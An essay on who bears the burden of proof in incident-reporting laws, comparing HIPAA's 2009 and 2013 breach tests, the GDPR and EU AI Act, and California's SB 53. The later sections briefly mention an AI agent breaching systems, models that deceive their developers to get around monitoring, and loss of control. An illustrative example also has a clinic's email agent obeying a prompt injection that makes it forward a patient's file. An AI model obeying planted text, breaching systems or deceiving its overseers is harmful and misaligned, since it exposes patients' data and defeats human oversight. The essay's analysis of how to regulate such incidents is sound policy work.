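# Who should have to prove an AI incident was harmless before reporting is waived

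## How a reporting law decides who must prove what

An incident-reporting law requires an organisation to tell someone outside it when something has gone wrong. Such reporting systems have long existed in nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, dams and healthcare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies these among nine American industries for lessons about AI. AI laws came later. Since 2023, China has required companies to report some of what their generative AI produces. The European Union included a reporting duty in its 2024 AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models.

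Under all of these laws, an organisation often has to decide whether to report an incident before it knows whether anyone was hurt. For example, an intruder may have been in a database for a week, and nobody can tell whether the records were copied. A legislature can treat such an incident as harmful until the organisation shows otherwise, treat it as harmless until evidence of harm turns up, or require a report of the intrusion whether or not it caused harm. When an incident leaves little evidence, that choice decides whether anyone outside the organisation hears of it.

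### The parts of a reporting duty

The American health-privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996) is a useful example because its regulations set out each part of the duty to report. The first part is the trigger, the event that makes the law apply. In eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, the US government's online text of the rule, the trigger is any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information that the privacy rules do not permit. There are exceptions. If a staff member opens the wrong patient's file by mistake and in good faith, it does not count as a breach as long as the information goes no further. Organisations also do not have to notify anyone about data they had properly encrypted, according to HHS, the US health department.

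A trigger usually catches many more events than a regulator wants to read about, so most laws add a threshold, the level of harm or risk at which a report becomes due. They also set a deadline. HIPAA allows at most 60 calendar days from the first day the organisation knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, so ignoring signs of a breach does not extend the deadline. Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, is much stricter, giving organisations 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the supervisory authority. The length of the deadline matters because investigators may well have worked out what happened after two months, but are often still guessing after three days.

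The recipient of a report can be a regulator, the affected people or the public, and each uses the information differently. Under HIPAA, the organisation must write to every individual affected by a breach. If the breach involves more than 500 residents of one state, it must also notify prominent media outlets there. It must notify the Secretary of Health and Human Services at the same time as the individuals if the breach involves 500 people or more, and in a yearly report if it involves fewer.

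The last element is the penalty for failing to report, which under HIPAA is a fine that the organisation can contest before an administrative judge. Wei and Heim point out that a reporting system can be meant for learning from accidents or for holding companies to account, and that these aims often call for conflicting designs, since the prospect of a fine may deter the people whose reports would be most informative.

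### Proof when there is no judge

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the facts remain uncertain. American lawyers divide it into the burden of production, which determines who must present evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses "if the evidence is closely balanced" (*Schaffer v. Weast*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2005).

That case shows that the burden of proof can decide the outcome. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, rejected their Maryland school district's plan for his schooling and wanted the district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden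 on the parents, following the ordinary default that whoever seeks relief must prove the case.

Two of the Court's reasons apply poorly to incident reporting. The Court remarked that very few cases end in a true tie. That is plausible for a lawsuit, where both sides have had months to collect evidence, but less so for a company three days into an investigation. The parents had argued that nobody should have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". The Court answered that this principle has many exceptions, and that the parents could inspect the school's records and get an independent evaluation, at public expense if necessary. A regulator has no comparable access to an incident that a company has kept to itself, because it does not know the incident happened.

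The law lets an organisation waive reporting by deciding for itself that it need not report an incident. In practice, a privacy officer or head of security reads the logs, then records and files a conclusion, and no one argues the other side. "Proving" that an incident was harmless therefore means holding evidence that would satisfy a regulator who asks about it after a complaint or a leak, possibly years later. For this reason, HHS advises organisations to keep the risk assessment behind each waiver, or a record of the exception they relied on. *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that the GDPR goes further and requires a company to document every breach, including those it does not report.

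If a HIPAA dispute reaches a hearing, the procedural rules in the eCFR split the burden of proof. The organisation must prove that it complied with the notification rules, and the government must prove its case on the other questions of liability. Roughly, the government has to show that an improper disclosure took place, and the organisation has to show that it was entitled not to give notice. An organisation that would rather not argue that point can notify without doing a risk assessment, which HHS expressly permits.

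Both sides at such a hearing must meet the same standard of proof, "a preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. This standard sets how convincing the evidence must be, and it is separate from the threshold, which sets how much risk from the incident is too much. The two are easy to confuse because both can sound like probabilities. For example, a HIPAA organisation has to show that it is more likely than not (the standard) that the probability of compromise was low (the threshold).

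A legislature need not copy the standards of proof that courts use. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2011) asked how strong the evidence should be to make society as well off as possible. He found a trade-off between deterring harmful conduct and not discouraging useful conduct, and concluded that the best requirement depends on factors almost entirely distinct from those behind "more likely than not". He was writing about liability in court, but reporting duties seem to pose the same kind of trade-off, between missed incidents and wasted or harmful reports.

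### Three kinds of rule

Under a presume-harm rule, an organisation must report an incident unless it shows that the risk was low. HIPAA, the clearest example, treats an improper disclosure as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability that the data was compromised.

Under a harm-first rule, by contrast, no report is due until somebody has established harm, or a stated likelihood of harm. The EU AI Act's duty to report a "serious incident" is a harm-first rule. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the Act's definition as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline also depends on the harm. A provider has two days to report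 the infrastructure cases, ten to report a death and fifteen otherwise. The duty applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU's legislators provisionally agreed a new timetable for the high-risk rules on 7 May 2026.

An event-based rule requires a report whenever a listed event occurs, whether or not it did harm. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report any "illegal content" to the government, as Wei and Heim note, and the duty applies even if no reader believed the content or acted on it. The American category of control incident, which federal guidance introduced in October 2026, is also defined by what an AI agent did. It covers significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's limits. Someone still has to decide what is "illegal" or "significant", but the argument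 is about how to describe the event rather than about its consequences.

Real statutes mix these kinds of rule. California's SB 53, for instance, lists several harms and one kind of deceptive model behaviour that need not have hurt anyone. The GDPR applies two kinds of rule to the same breach, depending on who must be told. A company must tell the regulator unless it "is able to demonstrate" that a risk to people is unlikely, which is a presume-harm rule (Recital 85, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*). It must tell the affected people only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, which is close to a harm-first rule (Recital 86, reproduced by the law firm Alston & Bird). This division is sensible because a company that is unsure of the risk can get help from a regulator with less at stake. The EDPB (2023), the board of European data-protection regulators, observes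 that a company that notifies its regulator can get advice on whether to inform individuals, and that the regulator may order it to do so.

That arrangement may change, because the European Commission has proposed extending the deadline for notifying the regulator to 96 hours and aligning the thresholds to focus on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal was still awaiting a committee decision after amendments in July 2026, according to the security vendor Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. If the final text uses the wording that now governs notices to individuals ("likely to result in a high risk"), it will shift the burden of proof as well as the threshold. That is arguably a larger change than the extra day, which commentary tends to focus on.

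### Where the rules disagree

A small model makes the difference between the first two kinds exact. Suppose the evidence supports only a range of probabilities of harm, from a lowest defensible figure L to a highest defensible figure U. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes such a range as a committee whose members each hold their own probability, so L is the lowest figure on the committee and U the highest. Call the reporting threshold t.

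- A harm-first rule requires a report if L is at least t. Even the most optimistic member has to concede that the risk is high enough.
- A presume-harm rule requires a report unless U is below t. Even the most pessimistic member has to agree that the risk is low.

The two rules give different answers only when t is above L and no higher than U. For example, suppose the threshold is 10% and the incident is an intrusion into a customer database. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

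| State of the evidence | L to U | Harm-first rule | Presume-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs, which show almost no access to the records | 1% to 2% | No report | No report |
| No logs | 1% to 60% | No report | Report |
| A criminal offers some of the records for sale | 50% to 95% | Report | Report |

An event-based rule that listed intrusions would require a report in every row, and the company would not need to estimate anything.

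The burden of proof determines the outcome in the middle row. The intrusion may have been the same as in the row above, but here the company cannot rule out the bad possibilities, and the two rules make different people bear the consequences of that ignorance. If the company had been able to settle on one exact probability, L and U would be equal and the rules would always agree, whatever that probability was.

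A legislature can't get the same effect by keeping a harm-first rule and lowering the threshold. L is 1% both with and without the logs, so a harm-first rule has to treat the two cases alike at every threshold. If t is 1%, the company must report both, including the one whose logs show that almost nothing happened. If t is any higher, it doesn't have to report either.

The standard of proof affects how wide the range is. A regulator who insists on near-certainty will not let a company dismiss unlikely possibilities, so U rises and a waiver becomes harder to defend under a presume-harm rule. No statute mentioned above gives t as a percentage, and HIPAA's "low probability" has no official number, so in practice companies and regulators argue about all three quantities at once.

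### Harm, compromise and the failure of a safeguard

The model does not specify which outcome the probability refers to. Discussions of incident reporting shift between harm to people, compromise of data and failure of a safeguard, but any one of these can occur without the others.

An AI agent that handles a clinic's email might receive a message containing a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. Suppose the text tells the agent to forward a patient's file to an outside address, and the agent does so. A safeguard has failed, even if the address doesn't exist or the message bounces. Whether the data has been compromised depends on whether someone receives the file, and harm to the patient depends on what the recipient then does. A stranger who opens the file and deletes it has compromised the data but, as far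 as anyone can tell, hasn't hurt the patient. Harm can also occur without a safeguard failing or data leaking, as when a chatbot working as its makers intended gives someone dangerous medical advice.

Wei and Heim also distinguish a harm event from a near miss, which did no harm but could foreseeably have done so. The bounced email is a near miss by any definition. The deleted file is a near miss if the law counts harm to people, but a completed incident if it counts compromise of data. HIPAA has used both standards. Its earlier test was a "significant risk of harm" to the person, and the law firm Verrill says a privacy official could reasonably decide under that test that a breach was not damaging enough to mention. The later wording replaced this with the probability that the data had been compromised. A company can have strong evidence about harm to people and almost none about compromise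 of data, or the reverse.

The evidence also comes from different places. The clinic can usually establish from the agent's record that it obeyed the planted text. To learn whether anyone opened the file, the clinic needs mail-server logs and perhaps the recipient's cooperation. Harm may appear only months later, in the patient's bank statements or an insurer's letter, where the clinic will never see it. For the same incident, the range from L to U therefore tends to be narrow for the failed safeguard, wider for the compromise and widest for the harm, and the burden of proof matters more at each step. A law that attaches its duty to the failed safeguard avoids most of that uncertainty, provided somebody notices the failure. Automated monitoring cannot guarantee that. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of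 the incidents.

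## The case for presuming harm

HIPAA is the best place to study the argument for presuming harm, because HHS has applied two different tests to the same hospitals and insurers. The 2009 test was the harm an incident might do to the patient, while the 2013 test, still in force, is the risk that someone has compromised the data. HHS put the burden of proof on the organisation from the start, but many organisations did not read the 2009 rule that way, and lawyers often mistakenly describe the 2013 change as a transfer of that burden.

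### The 2009 test and its critics

Congress created the duty to notify in the HITECH Act of February 2009 and gave HHS 180 days to write the regulations. The Act defined a breach as unauthorised access or disclosure that "compromises the security or privacy" of health information, but did not define "compromises". HHS interpreted the word in *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) to mean posing "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual".

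A hospital that leaked data therefore had to consider how the leak could harm the patient. HHS thought there might be no significant risk if the data revealed only the patient's name and the fact of a hospital visit, but the risk was higher if it revealed cancer treatment, a stay at a substance abuse clinic, or a Social Security number. HHS wanted to match the many state laws that already had a harm test, and commenters had warned that patients flooded with letters about trivial incidents might panic or stop paying attention.

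Six members of the House of Representatives who had helped write the Act, including Henry Waxman, John Dingell and Joe Barton, objected to the test in a letter to the Secretary of Health on 1 October 2009. They wrote that the Act "does not imply a harm standard" and that House members had considered and rejected such a standard during drafting, according to Bloomberg Law's *New HIPAA Regulations* (2013). They asked HHS to revise or repeal the test as soon as it could.

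Consumer groups also told HHS that the harm test set too high a bar and left too much to the organisation's discretion. They argued that patients who heard about every improper disclosure could judge the danger for themselves and take precautions. This seems right at least some of the time, since a patient may know that her records were sent to a former husband's address, and the hospital almost certainly doesn't.

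HHS counted about 70 comments on the harm test, with roughly 60 in favor and 10 opposed (Federal Register, 2013). The supporters were mostly healthcare providers, insurers and professional associations, along with some members of Congress. HHS still withdrew a nearly finished version of the final rule from White House review in 2010 (Bloomberg BNA, 2013), and it adopted a different test in January 2013.

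### Why HHS changed it

HHS said that some people had read the 2009 test as setting a much higher threshold than it had intended. It also accepted that "harm to an individual" was too subjective, and that organisations would reach different answers on the same facts. Some commenters asked whether the default was to notify unless the organisation ruled out a significant risk, or to notify only once somebody had demonstrated one.

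In the 2009 document, HHS gave the organisation the burden of demonstrating that no breach had occurred, and told it to record its risk assessment for that purpose. But the burden appeared in a separate section from the definition of a breach. A privacy officer who read only the definition could easily conclude that nothing was reportable until someone found a significant risk. Bloomberg Law's lawyers similarly described the old rule as requiring notice only if there was evidence of such a risk. So HHS had written a rule that presumed harm, with a high threshold, and at least some of the industry treated it as a rule that required evidence of harm first. Reece Hirsch, a lawyer at Morgan Lewis, told Bloomberg BNA that HHS was concerned that some were "abusing the latitude" it had given them.

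The 2013 rule moved the presumption into the definition of a breach. It also lowered the threshold from a significant risk of harm to anything more than a low probability that the data was compromised. "Presuming harm" is therefore a loose name for what a HIPAA organisation now has to do, since it must presume that the data was compromised but need not presume anything about injury to the patient. Even if a hospital is quite sure that a stranger who read and kept a patient's file will never misuse it, the hospital probably still has to write to the patient.

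I would be wrong to call the separation complete, however.

HHS dropped its old definition of "compromises" without replacing it, and eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* still had none in August 2026. In its commentary, HHS tells organisations to consider whether a recipient could use the data "in a manner adverse to the individual", which makes harm part of the assessment again.

HHS also refused to go as far as the six House members wanted. They had described the Act's standard as "black and white", and some commenters asked for notice after every improper disclosure. HHS replied that this would be extremely burdensome and would produce many notices about incidents that had compromised nothing. It agreed with industry that such notices could cause needless anxiety and eventually apathy. The standard it adopted came largely from a more moderate group of critics, who had proposed judging the risk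 to the data by four factors.

### What the industry's lawyers said

Industry argued in writing that the harm test fitted the statute and state law, kept costs down and spared patients pointless letters. It also argued that the organisation should decide because it knew most about the incident.

Lawyers who advised the industry disagreed about how much the new rule had changed. Lisa Sotto of Hunton & Williams called it "a dramatic shift away from [the focus on] injury to the individual". She complained that clients would now need a formal risk assessment even for incidents they did not believe were notifiable. Lawyers at Duane Morris, writing on Mondaq, thought the new standard "likely to be hard to meet" and inferred that HHS wanted organisations to disclose the vast majority of breaches. They also doubted that it had removed the subjectivity, since estimating the probability of compromise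 would still depend heavily on judgement. National Law Review's *More on the Final HIPAA Omnibus Rule* (2013) predicted more notifications, but Kirk Nahra of Wiley Rein told Bloomberg BNA that the change would probably make little difference to when patients were notified.

Sotto's complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the 2009 rule already required a documented risk assessment. The 60-day deadline is a more serious problem because it runs from the discovery of the incident. Commenters had asked HHS to count only from when an investigation concluded that a breach had occurred, but HHS refused, saying that 60 days was enough for both the investigation and the letters. Because of the presumption, an organisation whose investigation is still inconclusive near the deadline has to notify. Nahra and the National Law Review contradict each other on the volume of notices, and the HIPAA report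 counts give some evidence on who was right.

### The four factors

An organisation that wants to waive notification must consider at least four factors and weigh them together. HHS illustrated each in its 2013 commentary.

The nature and extent of the data include how sensitive it is and how easily someone could identify the patient. A list of names, addresses and hospital identification numbers identifies people, so a waiver would be difficult. A list of discharge dates and diagnoses could be nearly anonymous in a large city, but in a small town a rare diagnosis may point to one person.

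That answer can change depending on who received the data. If it went to another organisation bound by HIPAA, the probability of compromise may be lower, because that organisation also has a duty to protect it. If a list of treatment dates and diagnoses went to the patients' employer, the employer could match the dates against its absence records and work out who had which illness.

Organisations must also find out whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data, or only had the opportunity to. HHS gives the example of a stolen laptop that is later recovered. If a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files, the organisation can conclude that the thief did not acquire the data. But if someone receives a letter by mistake, opens it and calls to report the error, that person has still acquired the information.

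The extent of mitigation depends on what the organisation did afterwards, such as getting the recipient to promise to destroy the data. HHS lets organisations rely more on a promise from an employee or another healthcare organisation than on one from certain outsiders.

No single factor decides the matter. Suppose a clinic faxes a record to the wrong medical practice, and a physician there calls to say that he has destroyed it. The physician has received the data, but he has a professional duty of confidentiality and the paper is gone. HHS thought that the clinic might be able to show a low probability of compromise. The rule therefore does not require certainty or even physical evidence, and a telephone call from a recipient with such a duty can be enough.

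### Exceptions, records and the 500-person line

The definition of a breach excludes three kinds of incident. The first is a staff member's good-faith mistake, which does not include a receptionist looking up a friend's treatment. The second is an accidental disclosure between two people at the same organisation who are both authorised to see patient data. The third is a disclosure to someone who could not reasonably have retained the information, such as a patient who is handed someone else's discharge papers and gives them back before reading them.

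HHS applied this last exception to an insurer that mails benefit statements to the wrong people. The insurer can exclude any envelopes the post office returns unopened. It must treat the others as potential breaches, although the same error caused both.

The organisation must prove that an exception applies, just as it must prove a low probability that the data was compromised. In 2013 HHS also abolished an automatic exemption for records stripped of birth dates, zip codes, names and other direct identifiers. It expected most incidents involving such records to remain exempt from notice, but only after a risk assessment.

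The organisation has to keep documents good enough to meet its burden of proof. Bloomberg Law advised clients to document every decision not to notify with memoranda, reports and forensic evidence. One commenter wanted HHS to also require an independent firm to assess the risk. HHS declined, saying the burden of proof already gave organisations "adequate incentive" to assess the risk diligently.

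The presumption, the four factors and the 60-day limit for writing to patients are the same for one record or a million. The 500-person threshold affects how soon organisations must tell the government and how public the breach becomes. HHS must publish a list of organisations with breaches affecting more than 500 people. Organisations log smaller breaches and report them yearly, within 60 days of the end of the year in which they discovered them. HHS can therefore learn of a 499-record breach almost fourteen months after an organisation discovers it in early January.

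The number of people affected is a crude measure of an incident's importance. If a clinic sends one patient's HIV status to that patient's employer, the incident goes in the annual log, while sending 600 appointment reminders to the wrong addresses could require a press notice. But an organisation can often count the people affected early, when the consequences are still unknown.

### Similar presumptions in other laws

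Other regulators have written presumptions of their own, but they differ in what the organisation has to show.

| Rule | What excuses the organisation from notifying | What the test is about |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, 2009 | No significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm | The patient |
| HIPAA, since 2013 | A low probability of compromise | The data |
| GDPR Article 33, notice to the regulator | A risk to people's rights and freedoms is unlikely | The people affected |
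| FTC health breach rule | Reliable evidence that nobody acquired the data, or reasonably could have | The data |
| FCC 2023 rule, notice to customers | A reasonable determination that harm to customers is not likely | The customer |

Article 33 of the GDPR is closer to HIPAA's old test than to its new one because it concerns risk to people. A company that can show that thieves took only trivial data therefore has a better chance of being excused from reporting in Europe. The threshold for reporting is still low, because a company must report a breach unless it is "unlikely" to put people at risk. The accompanying recital, rather than the article itself, assigns the burden of proof, and the GDPR's accountability principle requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. The 72-hour limit and the existing threshold were still law on 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense.

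The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, issued its health breach rule in August 2009 for companies outside HIPAA, such as vendors of personal health records. Bloomberg BNA notes that the rule had no harm test. Instead, a company must presume that anyone who had unauthorised access to data also acquired it, unless the company has reliable evidence to the contrary. If the data was acquired without authorisation, the company has to notify, however harmless it thinks the recipient is. The FTC used the same presumption in a 2023 amendment to its data-security rule for financial companies. This version seems the easiest to administer, since a company can sometimes tell from its logs whether an intruder copied a file, but never whether the intruder will use it.

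The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, adopted a rule in December 2023 that presumes harm itself. A carrier must notify customers unless it can reasonably determine that they are unlikely to be harmed.

The FCC rule's legal position is precarious. A panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it 2–1 in August 2025, but the full court vacated that decision on 31 July 2026, according to an updated note by Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the full court heard the case again in October. The FCC has meanwhile been considering repealing the rule, which its chairman, Brendan Carr, voted against in 2023. The rule's effective date is also unclear. Cooley's *Court of Appeals Upholds FCC Data Breach Reporting and Notification Rules* (2025) described the order as largely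 effective since 2024, whereas another law firm's article on Mondaq treated the effective date as still to come after the 2025 ruling.

The litigation has little to do with whether presuming harm is reasonable. The telephone companies argue that the FCC lacks authority over this kind of customer data, and that Congress barred the rule when it struck down a similar one in 2017.

### Who holds the evidence

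HHS defended its 2013 rule mostly on grounds of clarity and consistency. The stronger argument for presuming harm has three premises: the organisation holds the evidence about its own incident, it benefits from not reporting, and a rule that requires reporting only once harm is shown rewards it for keeping poor logs. If all three are true, the organisation should have to report when the evidence doesn't settle whether the incident was harmful.

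A hospital knows more about its own servers than its patients or HHS do. Industry relied on this when it argued that organisations should make the decision. The 2013 rule partly follows that approach by letting the organisation decide, but the organisation must be able to justify its decision later.

But the hospital does not hold all the evidence. A cloud provider may have the logs, and only the recipient of a misdirected letter knows whether it was copied. Reporting laws can do little about the recipient, but HIPAA does require contractors to report breaches to the hospital. If the contractor is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days start when the contractor discovers the breach, so the hospital can't gain time by leaving the evidence with someone else.

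The premise is weakest for injury, because the patient usually sees the evidence and the hospital doesn't. This is a good reason to presume compromise rather than injury, and arguably a better one than the subjectivity HHS complained of. It also limits how far the argument extends to AI. A company whose chatbot gave someone dangerous instructions has a record of the conversation, but may not know what the person did next.

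### Who gains from silence

Notification costs an organisation money and damages its reputation. It has to pay for letters and a telephone line, it may appear on the government's public list, and patients may sue. Most of the benefit goes to the patients, who can watch their accounts or change their passwords.

But staying silent is also risky. Bloomberg Law put the maximum HIPAA penalty in 2013 at $50,000 per violation, up to $1.5 million in a year, and state attorneys general could also sue. Whether silence saves money depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that notification would cost a hospital $200,000 and that the penalty for wrongly staying silent is $1.5 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is $150,000 and silence is cheaper, but at 20% it rises to $300,000 and notifying is cheaper.

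The burden of proof affects this calculation because it determines when failing to report is a violation. A hospital with inconclusive evidence can stay silent without risking a penalty if the rule requires reporting only once harm is shown, but it breaks the law by staying silent if the rule presumes harm. That changes its behaviour only if it thinks someone might find out, so HHS's confidence in "adequate incentive" seems a little optimistic. The hospital group Sentara did pay a penalty for under-reporting, but after a patient had complained.

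The premise also assumes that everyone in an organisation shares its interest in staying silent. Silence does benefit the organisation, but that will not affect every decision. A privacy officer, for example, may expect blame for a waiver that turns out badly but none for an unnecessary notification letter, and so may prefer to notify even when the hospital would save money by keeping quiet.

### Poor logs

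The claim about logs is the most distinctive part of the argument, and simple arithmetic supports it. In a hypothetical case, an intruder has been in a hospital's database, and notifying everyone would cost $400,000. If the hospital has good logs, there is a 70% chance they will show that the records were untouched and a 30% chance they will show copying. Without logs, nobody will ever know whether the records were copied.

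| Rule | Expected cost of notice without logs | Expected cost of notice with logs | Effect of having logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-first | $0 | $120,000 | Costs $120,000 |
| Presume-harm | $400,000 | $120,000 | Saves $280,000 |

Under the harm-first rule, logs can only hurt the hospital, since they may reveal a duty to notify that it would otherwise have escaped, but under the presume-harm rule they may release it from a duty it already has. If one notification costs N and the chance that the logs are clean is q, logs cost the hospital (1 − q)N on average under the harm-first rule and save it qN under the presume-harm rule. The difference between the two effects is N, or $400,000, whatever the value of q.

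Hospitals also keep logs to catch intruders and comply with security rules, so a harm-first rule will not make them all stop logging, but it does remove a reason to pay for better logs.

However, this argument applies only to logs that show what an intruder did, and an organisation needs other monitoring to discover the intruder. A presumption has no effect on an incident that nobody notices, and it may make discovery more burdensome because every intrusion the hospital detects brings a presumed duty to notify. HIPAA's reasonable-diligence test for discovery addresses this problem, but a regulator can enforce it only if the breach comes to light some other way.

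### When nobody can prove the negative

The most persuasive objection is that some organisations can't show that the risk was low at any reasonable cost. If an employee leaves an unencrypted laptop on a train and it never turns up, for example, the organisation can't have it forensically examined, however diligent it is afterwards. HHS had already considered such cases in 2009, when it said that an organisation could not reasonably delay notification in the hope of recovering a lost computer.

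The organisation could often have avoided this problem. If it had encrypted the laptop properly, it would not have to notify anyone. The 2013 rule also requires it to show only a low probability that the data was compromised, and it can use indirect evidence, as the clinic with the misdirected fax could. If it fails to show this, the immediate consequence is a duty to send letters rather than a finding that it injured someone.

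This does not fully answer the objection, because an unnecessary letter still has a cost. Suppose that each notice costs $12, including the patient's time and worry, and that an early warning saves a patient $150 on average if someone has taken the data. Notification is then worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 8%. The true probability for lost laptops might be well above or below that. If most incidents of a certain kind are harmless, presuming harm will produce mostly unnecessary letters, however sensible it is to put the burden of proof on the party with the evidence.

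A legislature can exempt the kinds of incident that are usually harmless, as Congress did for good-faith mistakes by staff. But it is hard to learn which kinds those are, because the incidents investigators can resolve may differ from the ones they can't. A thief who wipes the logs is harder to investigate than a clerk who opens the wrong file, and probably more dangerous.

The harm done by a mistaken notice also depends on who receives it. A letter about a lost laptop might distress a patient but not a regulator, and the regulator can compare it with similar reports from other organisations. The GDPR's presumption covers only reports to the regulator, so it is easier to justify than HIPAA's, which also covers letters to patients.

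## The case for requiring harm to be shown first

A report that goes only to a regulator doesn't frighten patients, but it takes a company time to write and an official time to read. Defenders of rules that require harm to be shown first think most of that effort is wasted when nobody knows yet whether the incident hurt anyone. Their view has largely prevailed in AI law. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all tie most of their reporting duties to deaths, injuries or other serious damage, and the California and New York legislatures did so by narrowing broader bills.

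### Attention and early mistakes

Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review every report from a frontier developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September. A broader reporting duty would therefore take staff time even if the extra reports were not worth reading. Many might not be, since AI companies also have routine security incidents such as lost laptops and phishing. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". The office had already concluded that the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold.

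This argument is weaker for frontier AI than for health data, because very few companies train frontier models. If each of them reported several incidents a month, a small specialist team could probably still read every report.

Early information is also often wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. A regulator who acts on a mistaken report could warn the wrong people or demand the wrong repair.

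Whether a company should wait depends on how much harm the delay does compared with a false alarm. Suppose that on day 3 a company puts the chance that an incident is serious at 30%, and expects to know for certain by day 15. Reporting on day 3 carries a 70% chance of a false alarm, while waiting until day 15 carries a 30% chance that the regulator hears of a real emergency 12 days late. If a false alarm does harm c, and each day's delay in a real emergency does harm d, then reporting early is better when 0.3 × 12d is greater than 0.7c, or when d is more than about a fifth of c.

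When an incident is over and nobody can do anything more about it, delaying the report does almost no harm, so the company may as well finish its investigation first. When a thief still has a copy of a dangerous model, delay could do enormous harm. The unreliability of early facts is therefore a good reason to give companies longer to report incidents that are over, but not to wait until someone is hurt. Both California and the EU also make early mistakes less harmful by letting companies correct or complete a first report later.

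### Liability and enforcement

A company's first account of an incident may be its least accurate, and anyone who later sues the company will want to quote it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, but the Attorney General and the emergency office can still pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the enacted text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The exemption also doesn't obviously stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. The European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a claimant can still use the facts in the report. A harm-first rule at least spares companies this risk for incidents that hurt nobody.

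A harm-first rule reduces the number of legally dangerous reports, but it still requires the important ones, where somebody was hurt. Those reports carry the most liability, and the rule doesn't make them any safer to file. If liability is the main worry, a legislature could deal with it more directly by restricting how courts and prosecutors may use the reports.

I find the argument from enforcement more convincing.

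Deaths and injuries leave evidence outside the company, with the police, hospitals, insurers and families, so a regulator has some chance of noticing when a company fails to report one. If an AI system misbehaves in a company's own data centre and hurts nobody, the regulator will probably never find out unless an employee talks. Since a penalty deters only companies that expect someone to discover the violation, a duty to report harm may achieve more compliance than a broader duty that companies can safely ignore. Proving in court that someone died is also easier than proving that a company should have judged a risk to be more than low. That matters for a law like SB 53, under which a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

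The weakness of this argument is that outsiders may see an injury without seeing that AI contributed to it. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer has the chat records, which may also be on the criminal's phone. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A regulator that has received no reports can't easily tell whether companies had nothing to report or chose not to report.

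### What California requires

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four alternative parts, which lawyers call limbs.

| Limb | Does it require death or injury? | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or copying of a frontier model's weights | Yes | The access, modification or copying resulted in the death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Harm, but not necessarily to people | The harm came from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
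| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes | The loss of control caused the death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No | It happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |

An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. According to the committee, one of the amendments made to address opponents' concerns limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those "that actually result in harm".

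The effect is clearest when a model's weights are stolen. If a criminal group copies a frontier model, the developer has no duty under this part of the law to tell California until the theft results in a death or a bodily injury, however minor. But the developer can't see what the group does with its copy, so it may never learn that the duty has arisen.

The catastrophic-harm limb has a different problem, which is that it may exclude deaths below its threshold. The underlying risk must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's or user's control. Suppose a model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills ten people. On a literal reading, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries has not materialised,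 so the developer could argue that it has nothing to report, though a court might well reject that argument.

The committee seems to have expected the law to cover more than this. Its analysis gives the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident that a developer must report to law enforcement immediately. But a weapon that nobody has used has not yet harmed anyone, so it is hard to see which part of the law would apply unless the model had also deceived its developer.

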